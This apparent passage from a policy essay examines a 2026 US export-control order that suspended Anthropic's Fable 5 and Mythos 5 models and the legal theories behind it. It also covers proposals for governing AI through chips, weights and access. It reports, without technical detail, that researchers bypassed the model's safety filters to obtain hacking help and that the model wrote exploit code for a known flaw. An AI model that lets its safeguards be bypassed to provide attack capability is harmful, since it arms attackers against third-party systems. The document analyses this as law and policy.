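The government's account comes mainly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that the bypass made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Politico that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and felt they had "proof".

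In the administration's view, Anthropic gave assurances about its safeguards that soon proved unreliable, then refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official called the export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic.

Anthropic described the bypass as narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known software flaws. Before release, it had worked with the U.S. and British governments and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a "universal" bypass, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic added that no developer could currently prevent every bypass, and that applying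 the government's standard to the whole industry would halt all new releases of leading models.

On June 30 Anthropic disclosed that, in one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company said that every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

Both sides accept that someone got around a safeguard, but they disagree about how much danger this created. Anthropic's account is more specific than Lutnick's order, which gave no technical details. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, writing that its models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". However, Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result.

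Officials also had reason to worry about more than the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with filters added, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If researchers could get past the filters in a narrow way within two days, someone else might find a broader way. But Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing center, examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, specialists in Lutnick's own department thought well of safeguards that he had treated as inadequate.

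Part of the disagreement is over which capabilities the government means to control. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* asks whether the target is only new capabilities or any sensitive ones. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defense if only new capabilities count. If any sensitive capability is enough, officials could restrict nearly every leading model.

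Some critics suspected that the June order was linked to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Sacks rejected suggestions of a link, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A California judge found the supply chain designation unlawful in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but a divided appeals court panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

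There is no direct evidence that the earlier dispute caused the export order, though the timing and Hegseth's reaction make the suspicion understandable. Two weeks after the order, the administration also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, to limit the release of a new model.

### How the government lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, without a license, to organizations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic described the approved group as U.S. organizations that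 operate and defend critical infrastructure.

The second letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5, so the government cleared the version with fewer safeguards first. This makes sense if officials were mainly concerned about who used the model, because they could check a short list of American organizations but not everyone who might sign up for Fable 5. The letter also eased Rozenshtein's concern that the order might bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the bypass.

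On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic in a letter: to actively look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

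Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, computing power for government research, and prompt notice of significant bypasses. It said some of these commitments continued earlier work with the government.

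These promises resemble the conditions BIS might attach to a license. But Anthropic negotiated them privately, so another developer can't tell from them what it would have to do to avoid a similar order.

### The powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter. These letters usually cover particular customers or a kind of product going to certain countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the letter.

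One was section 744.22 of the EAR, which restricts exports that would help the military intelligence services of China, Russia and certain other countries. BIS can send an "is informed" letter under this section when it finds an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach such a service. The item doesn't have to be on the control list, so the department did not need ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights that it had stopped enforcing.

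Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing a risk. The order's scope is harder to defend, because Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including Canadian lawyers and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Harvard Law Review also notes that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

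The department could answer that a Chinese officer can open an account under a false name and connect through a server in Toronto. A model on the internet does differ from a crate of machine parts in this way, and the risk supports checking users' identities and watching for suspicious behavior. It is a weaker reason to require a license for a known employee of a Canadian hospital. The section also provides for notices about "specific" exports, and all use by foreigners everywhere is hard to describe as specific.

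Lutnick's other ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817, the part of ECRA on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The statute allows interim controls and lists notices to individual companies as an example, which helps the department's case. But it also sets out a process for identifying the technologies that need control, with input from other agencies and the public, and the department had not announced such a process for these models.

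### Questions in Congress

On June 18 Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 and, if not, why it could skip that process. They also asked what facts supported the finding about military intelligence and who had done the technical tests (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

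The members asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all by the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to regain permission, who would decide, and whether other developers would receive letters.

They also asked how long Anthropic had had to fix the problem before the order. A person close to the company said officials first asked to speak with Amodei around noon on June 12 and did so within an hour and 15 minutes. The letter arrived about four hours later. Officials who say they pleaded "for hours" may be describing the same period. Four hours was hardly enough time to train and test a new filter, although Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable 5 while it worked on one.

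In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He explained that "is informed" letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

That explanation fits the usual practice for these letters, but it does not fully answer the members' question about section 4817. If the department needed section 4817 to justify the order, it may also have had to follow that section's process for identifying technologies. If section 744.22 was enough by itself, the department has to defend a worldwide ban under a rule about military intelligence in certain countries.

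Kessler also told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler named CAISI as the office responsible for assessments. Kessler did not say what CAISI had found before June 12.

### Did Anthropic export the weights?

The department could require a license only for an export, reexport or transfer of something subject to the EAR, whatever power it used. Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarize a lease. The question goes to a data center in Virginia, where the model runs and returns a summary. Anthropic might have exported the weights, the summary, or access to the running model.

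The weights are the easiest to fit into the EAR. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them "the actual technology item itself". But the lawyer never receives them. A control on the weights alone would have affected any copies Anthropic sent abroad and foreign employees with access to the file, but users could still have accessed Fable 5.

Lutnick's order referred to the models as a whole. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but it was not written with AI in mind.

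### Are a model's answers technology?

The model's answers do cross the border. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of an item, and does not require that a human wrote it. A model's explanation of how to build a controlled device could therefore be controlled technology, just as an engineer's could.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published before the order, describes a test of this idea. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, worked with an expert on the State Department's arms export rules to question models from four leading U.S. developers. Each model gave information that those rules would probably cover in at least one category of military equipment. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to defeat safeguards. They did not build anything to check the answers, so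 the test shows that the legal problem exists but not how useful the answers would be to a foreign army.

According to the essay, the company that runs the model is the exporter because it controls the safeguards and decides who gets access. Civil liability for an export violation doesn't depend on intent, so the company could still be liable if a user tricked the model.

The EAR exclude public information, and many of a model's answers only repeat it. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. Sending those instructions to one user does not publish them, even if anyone can sign up for the service.

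This theory would justify controls on some answers, but it does not explain why the Toronto lawyer needs a license to receive a lease summary, which is not technology for making or using a controlled item. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick's letter did not mention outputs or identify any controlled item they would help someone build. It adds that dangerous answers a model has not yet given are only potential technology.

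The theory also fits poorly with the answers in Amazon's report. BIS controls technology for developing intrusion software, but not plain descriptions of flaws or, in most cases, exploit code. If the flaws were already public, as Anthropic says, information about them was probably outside the EAR. Many control-list entries also cover only technology that is "required" for an item, a narrower term that Mayer Brown contrasts with the statute's "necessary". The department could have a better case with a detailed, original guide to writing attack software, but License Exception ACE would still allow many exports to private users.

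According to Rozenshtein, if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers, the department could justify a general ban by arguing that only blocking all foreign users would prevent an illegal export. The order's legality would then depend on how well the filters worked, which the two sides dispute.

### Is access an export?

The order makes the most sense if letting someone use a model is itself an export. This theory covers the Toronto lawyer and the student in Boston, whatever they ask the model, but it is also the hardest theory to reconcile with the EAR.

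The department can apply the order to users inside the United States only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. Fable 5's users see only its answers, and under BIS's 2016 explanation, the mere possibility of learning more is not a release.

To apply the order to users abroad, the department would have to show that Anthropic sent the model out of the country. BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing suggest that remote use doesn't meet that test. Mayer Brown also cites the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers thought the agency didn't already have power over remote use.

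The government's best reply is that access may gradually give away part of what makes a model valuable, if users train other models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The counterargument in the Harvard Law Review uses the example of object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the EAR's deemed export rule doesn't cover object code.

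That comparison is useful but doesn't settle the question, because distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code. A better objection is that distillation takes a very large number of answers. The risk of distillation could justify limits on bulk use or on particular customers, but a single answer, such as a summary of a lease, reveals almost nothing about the model.

BIS could also change its interpretation, because an advisory opinion is not a statute, but it has not openly done so. When it restricted rented computing power in November 2026, it again attached the license requirement to the chips and did not declare remote access an export. If BIS had been confident in the theory behind the Anthropic order, it could have regulated cloud services more directly.

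### Published material and other legal routes

Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 was published, since section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published technology and software. Harvard Law Review suggests that a widely used model might qualify. The argument seems weak for Fable 5, because material counts as published when the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. Hundreds of millions of people may have been able to use Fable 5, but none could download it or pass on a copy. The exclusion applies much more clearly to open-weight models, which is why an export order could do little about a foreigner who downloads one.

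The government had other options, including sanctions, but each had difficulties. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia. Those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars controls on "informational materials", a term that might cover a model's answers.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary entry under 0Y521, a category for items not yet on the control list. The entry could set technical thresholds for models from all developers. This would make the standard public but would not settle whether remote use is an export.

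### The lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The San Jose company, which builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to cancel the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

Legion has employees in Canada and had built its product around Fable 5. It said losing the model threatened its survival, according to TechSpot. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's claims that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. That argument relies on a limit in the emergency powers law, but Lutnick relied on ECRA, which has no such limit.

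The withdrawal came a week after Legion sued, and no ruling seems to have followed. The government could argue that there is nothing left for a court to decide, though Legion could reply that Lutnick expressly kept the power to restore the controls. ECRA exempts BIS from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, so Legion would probably have to show that the department clearly exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

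The most important legal question, whether using a model is an export, therefore remains open. Anthropic had little reason to spend months arguing about it when negotiation restored its product in less than three weeks. Other developers may make the same choice, which would let the government keep using a doubtful legal theory without having to defend it.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. The company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand. At the government's request, OpenAI gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company described it as a short-term step. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

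The June 2 executive order had assigned an NSA-led group to design a regular process. Under this process, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The executive order also states that it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

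The White House says it finished the framework on August 1, but it did not publish the text. The framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Chinese developers have no reason to volunteer for an American security review, and anyone can download their open models without U.S. government permission.

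On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices for records about the framework. It wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

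### Is this licensing?

The strongest claim that the government now has a licensing system for AI models comes from Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step created this system, but that the steps together did. The government reviews models before release, influences who gets them first, and approves their public launch. Since June 12, every developer also knows what can happen to a company that refuses a government request.

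Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion about the order itself. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, called the June order the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of a licensing system, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

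The administration can point to the text of the executive order, which makes participation voluntary for companies. Just Security notes that the order cites no statute that could support compulsory licensing. Officials also requested, rather than ordered, that OpenAI delay a launch, and OpenAI agreed.

Kessler's testimony makes that defense harder to accept, because a review is not fully voluntary when the head of the licensing agency links refusal to export controls. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

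Even so, "licensing" suggests a more settled system than the public record supports. A licensing law would normally define which models need approval, set a deadline and provide an appeal. Here companies face pressure without those rules, and nobody outside the process knows whether the government has let a developer decline a review without consequences. Anthropic's case also shows little about what happens to a company that refuses to take part, because Anthropic had shared Fable 5 with the government before release.

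The secrecy also creates practical problems. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, lists several things that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether developers may also share their models with foreign governments. British government testers had examined Fable 5 before its release, so a restriction on sharing could end a useful outside check.

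Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. Both want Congress to write the rules. Kessler told the House committee that more rules on the release of leading models were likely, but that more regulation does not mean more national security.

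## Which parts of the chip and hacking-tool controls fit AI models

A government that wants to restrict AI can control chips, rented computing power, model weights or access to a running model. Export controls work best on goods that buyers can't copy, that inspectors can find and count, and that only a few companies make. They also need a measurable limit that roughly tracks the danger, and they last longer if other governments apply similar rules.

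### Chips, rented compute, weights and access

| Feature | Chips | Rented compute | Closed weights | Access to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needs an advanced factory | Needs more chips | Quick and cheap | Only by imitation, through distillation |
| Counting | Serial numbers | Billing records | No reliable count of copies | Accounts and requests |
| Location | Known at sale, uncertain later | Data center known, customer often hidden | Any storage device | Server known, user easy to disguise |
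| Suppliers | Very few | Many cloud companies | A few leading developers | A few leading developers |
| Threshold | TPP | Total TPP of a data center | Training operations | Tests of ability, with no agreed limit |
| Foreign cooperation | Partial | Little | Almost none | Almost none |

Compute meets these tests best. Ansari names three properties that make it easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs a lot of hardware and power, governments can deny people chips, and compute is measurable as a number of operations.

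Renting keeps most of these advantages but hides the customer. Cloud companies already record chip-hours and power use for billing, though no company sees what its customers do elsewhere. Ansari cites software that used such signals to recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms if training runs are rare. If one job in a hundred is a training run, and the software is right 95 percent of the time about both training and other work, it will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs out of 10,000. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

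The chip and hacking-tool controls fit model weights worst. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that deleted a model might be unable to prove to a foreign government that no copy survived.

Access to a hosted model is much easier to control in practice. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can still act after release to watch for suspicious use, limit requests, improve the safeguards, close an account or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy that someone downloads.

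The government has clearer legal authority over model weights than over access to models, even though it can hardly track weights and a developer can cut off access in minutes. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, asks whether a system for controlling things can govern capabilities at all.

The compute thresholds do not measure danger directly. Tests of a model's abilities come closer, but their results depend on what the testers count. In July 2026, British and American government testers evaluated the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. It scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open model (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). But it never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, which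 the best closed models reached on about 20 of the 41 flaws. A rule with a limit of 30 percent would therefore have covered Kimi K3, but not if it counted only complete attacks.

### A bug-finding model under the hacking-tool rules

License Exception ACE lets most defenders receive hacking tools without a license. It is the closest thing in the EAR to a rule for a model that finds software flaws, but it applies only to listed items, and a general-purpose model probably isn't listed.

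Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, applied the usual export control tests to AI in 2026. Software that a control list doesn't name is controlled only if it is "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and technology only if it is "required" to reach a controlled level of performance. A basic learning algorithm usually fails that last test because it has many other uses. Data selected and labeled for one task is a better sign of what a model is for. By this reasoning, a company that retrained a model to direct attack software might have made a controlled tool, but the entry probably wouldn't cover Fable 5, which also does unrelated work such as summarizing leases.

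Suppose BIS listed flaw-finding models anyway, treated use over the internet as an export, and applied the conditions in eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*. A bank in Frankfurt that wanted to check its own systems would qualify, and so would one in Shanghai, because ACE gives favorable treatment to financial firms in nearly every country. The June 2026 order had no similar allowance for defenders.

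The bank's difficulty would be that the model can be used for both defense and attack. ACE doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without permission. Much of the software a bank runs also runs on other companies' computers. If the model finds a flaw, the bank can fix its own copy, but a dishonest employee could use the same answer to attack companies that haven't fixed theirs. Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar entries, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that defenders need a model to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She argues that developers can't remove this ability without making the model worse at defense.

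ACE's knowledge test may suit hosted models better than the tools BIS wrote it for. A company that sells a hacking tool learns little about its use after the sale, but a company that hosts a model would make a new "export" with every answer and can examine the requests, so it has many more chances to notice misuse. However, a bank that uses the model to find flaws in its code may not want an American company to read that code before the flaws are fixed.

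ACE would also cover most foreign engineers working in San Francisco, including Chinese citizens. It would exclude citizens of the most heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran, and many people who act for restricted governments. An employer can check nationality when it hires, but a public website would have to check every user, and a passport doesn't show whom a person works for. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an American specialist training the security staff of a company in a D:1 country. The staff may receive the tools without a license, but the specialist needs one if government officials and their outside consultants attend. A shared company account for an AI model would raise the same problem whenever a government's consultant used it.

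The deemed export rule doesn't apply to naturalized citizens or permanent residents, so Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect when they write that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the leading AI labs' engineers out of their own models. They write that up to 70 percent of the labs' technical staff are foreign-born, but they don't give the relevant figure, which is the share who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

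ACE excludes Iran even for incident response, so a Tehran hospital recovering from a cyberattack would get no help under it. A seller can refuse to ship a boxed product to Tehran, but a user there can reach a hosted model through a server in another country, so the rule mainly stops users who don't hide their location.

A flaw-finding model would also blur ACE's distinction between dealing with an actual flaw and improving security in general, because a general check of a Shenzhen company's code may turn up an actual flaw within minutes.

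ACE's most useful idea for AI is that it treats foreign users differently depending on who they are and what they are doing. A rule on models could apply such conditions only to the strongest hacking abilities, without restricting ordinary use. Anthropic did something similar by limiting Mythos 5 to trusted partners.

### Weights that anyone can download

These conditions no longer apply once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the EAR does not cover published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it.

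BIS has made two exceptions to that rule. The EAR still covers published encryption software unless it meets certain conditions, which have included telling the government where to find the source code. The EAR also covers files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, even after someone posts them online, so posting them can require a license. A rule on open weights could follow the first exception and require notice before publication, perhaps with test results, or follow the second and require permission.

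Weights resemble the gun files because a machine can use them immediately, while a person learns little by reading them. That could help the government in court, since the *Junger* decision on encryption code allowed it to regulate what code does. But the same decision requires the government to prove that a rule reduces a real harm, which is difficult if an equally capable foreign model is already free to download.

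The case for acting before publication is that open releases are irreversible, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says. The report also estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of open ones. Chris McGuire, the former U.S. official, told Schneider that if one took the June order at face value, he didn't see how the government could permit an open model as capable as Mythos. He guessed that open developers might catch up with Mythos in about eight months.

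The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Most attackers can't use the closed models without safeguards, so the practical gap was probably smaller.

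Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That is about the total memory of ten H200s. Chip controls therefore still restrict who can run the largest open models, although many people could rent ten chips.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing off open models, on its own, moves the risk to places that are harder to see and govern. This is a serious objection to a ban by one country, because Chinese developers now lead in open models and would not seek BIS's permission to release them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which release depends on demonstrated safety, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would hold back only the most capable models. Such a rule would do the most good when an American developer was about to publish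 a model clearly more dangerous than any already freely available.

### A public proposal and a private letter

BIS took comments on its 2015 hacking-tool rule while it was still a proposal, and the agency started over because of them. By contrast, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was binding as soon as it arrived.

The letter does better if the only measure is how quickly the government fixed the problem. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after 18 days, while almost seven years passed between the 2015 proposal and the date the amended rule took effect. Most of that time went to renegotiating the Wassenaar text and then turning it into a U.S. rule, and little went to reading comments. Throughout that period, the United States had no export control written specifically for spyware.

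But a mistake in a draft does much less harm than one in an order. Companies could read the 2015 proposal and object to it while they carried on working, whereas the June letter cut off Anthropic's customers the same evening. Outsiders also couldn't correct a text they hadn't seen. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes the open letter from security experts, led by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, who had to argue that the order hurt defenders more than attackers without knowing all the evidence behind it.

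Publishing a rule also exposes errors that make it too weak. In May 2022 BIS corrected a paragraph of the ACE license exception that had "inadvertently increased the scope of the exception", according to Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity*. The corrected paragraph lets companies send digital traces of an attack to police and courts in certain countries for investigations and prosecutions.

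The best argument for a private letter is that the government sometimes has to act quickly. Joseph Hoefer writes in Tech Policy Press that a government can't "un-export" a capability after it has spread. If someone had found a way to get dangerous attack tools from Fable 5, a two-month comment period would have been too slow to help.

A letter can also lead to a public rule. Just Security notes that such letters often come before broader restrictions, and the chip controls began this way. The department could have written to Anthropic first and then published criteria for every developer, but it settled the matter with Anthropic alone. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control authority "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

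Hoefer warns that individual decisions can add up to a system that nobody chose. He also sees a pull toward controlling any sensitive ability, because that is easier to administer. Deciding whether a model adds a new danger is harder, because officials have to know what other models around the world can already do.

An emergency letter would do less damage if it covered only the dangerous ability and expired after a few weeks unless the Commerce Department published its reasons. BIS could adopt both limits as policy without a new law, though a later commerce secretary could drop them.

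### Extending the controls to models

McGuire sees export controls as a way to get AI to the people the United States wants to have it, somewhat like the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. He counts only three companies at the leading edge, so the government would have few suppliers to supervise. He called the June order reactive and ad hoc, and wanted the administration to say in advance what companies may do at home and abroad.

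His case is strongest for closed weights, which BIS removed from the control list in November. Controlling their export would put little burden on companies, which already keep their most valuable weights secret, and would not affect ordinary users. It would not stop theft or distillation. Controls on access could do more against misuse and distillation, but they would take a service away from customers who depend on it.

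### Controlling only compute

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterward they would have to monitor even the small groups of chips that can run it. Controlling compute also avoids most of the legal problems over access and publication, because chips are physical goods.

Better training methods are the main threat to this approach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible first limit on training. At the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained at the limit with 3.7 × 10²³ operations, which about 120 H100s could perform in 90 days at 40 percent of their maximum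 speed. At the fastest rate, the compute needed falls sixtyfold each year. After three years, 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations would be enough, which a single H100 could perform in about 32 hours at the same speed.

The fastest rate may not last, but the range shows how hard it is to predict how long any fixed compute limit will stay useful. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the limit when a newer model matches the performance of earlier ones with less compute. To do this, officials would need to test what models can do, so even a rule based on compute would require judgments about models.

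Compute controls also come too late for a model that already exists, the problem the government faced in June. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control. It suggests combining compute thresholds with formal controls on access to models.

### The encryption precedent

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, think open-weight models revive the problem that defeated the encryption controls, since people can easily copy and share software. They also cite GPS as a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and after that it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments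 couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Graylin and Rosenwasser see the same reaction among companies. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised "borderless access". Japan's Sakana promoted a model "without the risk of export controls". They write that none of this was a coincidence, but the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of Z.ai's release, because the company can't have developed a large model in a day. A more lasting risk, according to CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, is that buyers will switch to inferior products and other countries will develop replacements.

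The comparison with encryption is limited because one engineer wrote PGP, which ran on ordinary computers, while training a leading AI model can take tens of thousands of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski note that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such models. They conclude that most states can't keep up with the leaders in training, and should run models on their own hardware and keep open models as a backup. Controls on access could therefore work until an open model with the same abilities appears.

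### A new law for dangerous models

Export law restricts foreign access, so it is a poor fit for a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands. If Fable 5's safeguards had really failed, an American criminal could have exploited the failure as easily as a Canadian one. Without a law written for AI, the government is left with "ad hoc legal contortions", according to CFR's *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

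*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an independent agency that would review leading models for 30 days before release. If someone reported an urgent threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to give written findings within 30 days. Courts could review its orders, which would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. A narrow bypass might require only a patch and monitoring, while a serious one could lead to restricted access.

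Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough, even though developers spend months testing their own models, because the agency would be checking one specific claim against tests it had already run. CAISI, the government's testing center, would supply the technical expertise, but it has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would cost about $84 million a year.

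Critics fear that companies or politicians would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the present system is worse, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the June shutdown. That is a fair answer, though companies and politicians would also have more to gain from capturing an agency with permanent power over every release. Congress may not act soon. The much simpler Remote Access Security Act was still in a Senate committee seven months after the House passed it.

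### International proposals

An American law would leave most foreign developers free to publish what they like. SIPRI's Brockmann suggests changes to the existing international system. Governments could explain when a model counts as "specially designed," add list entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, and name the uses that call for the strictest controls, such as fully autonomous weapons. New Wassenaar entries would need Russia's consent. Enforcement would also be difficult because customs officers can't see a file cross the border, so investigators would have to look for violations through audits and digital forensics.

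Other proposals would create new institutions to govern computing power. Ansari describes Belfield's plan for an international AI agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Barnett would put all large groups of AI chips in monitored data centers and prohibit training above a set limit. Countries would also restrict research that could undermine the limit and verify one another's compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a global chip registry and hardware that stops after a set number of operations.

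Much of the technology for these plans isn't ready. Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters inside chips, are the least developed. Location checks are closer to ready, but they can't show what a chip is computing.

A treaty would also need China's cooperation, but the U.S. controls aim to keep China behind. Barnett notes that inspectors could track new AI chips fairly easily today because few factories make them. If the controls lead China to build its own large chip industry, inspectors will have many more factories to watch.
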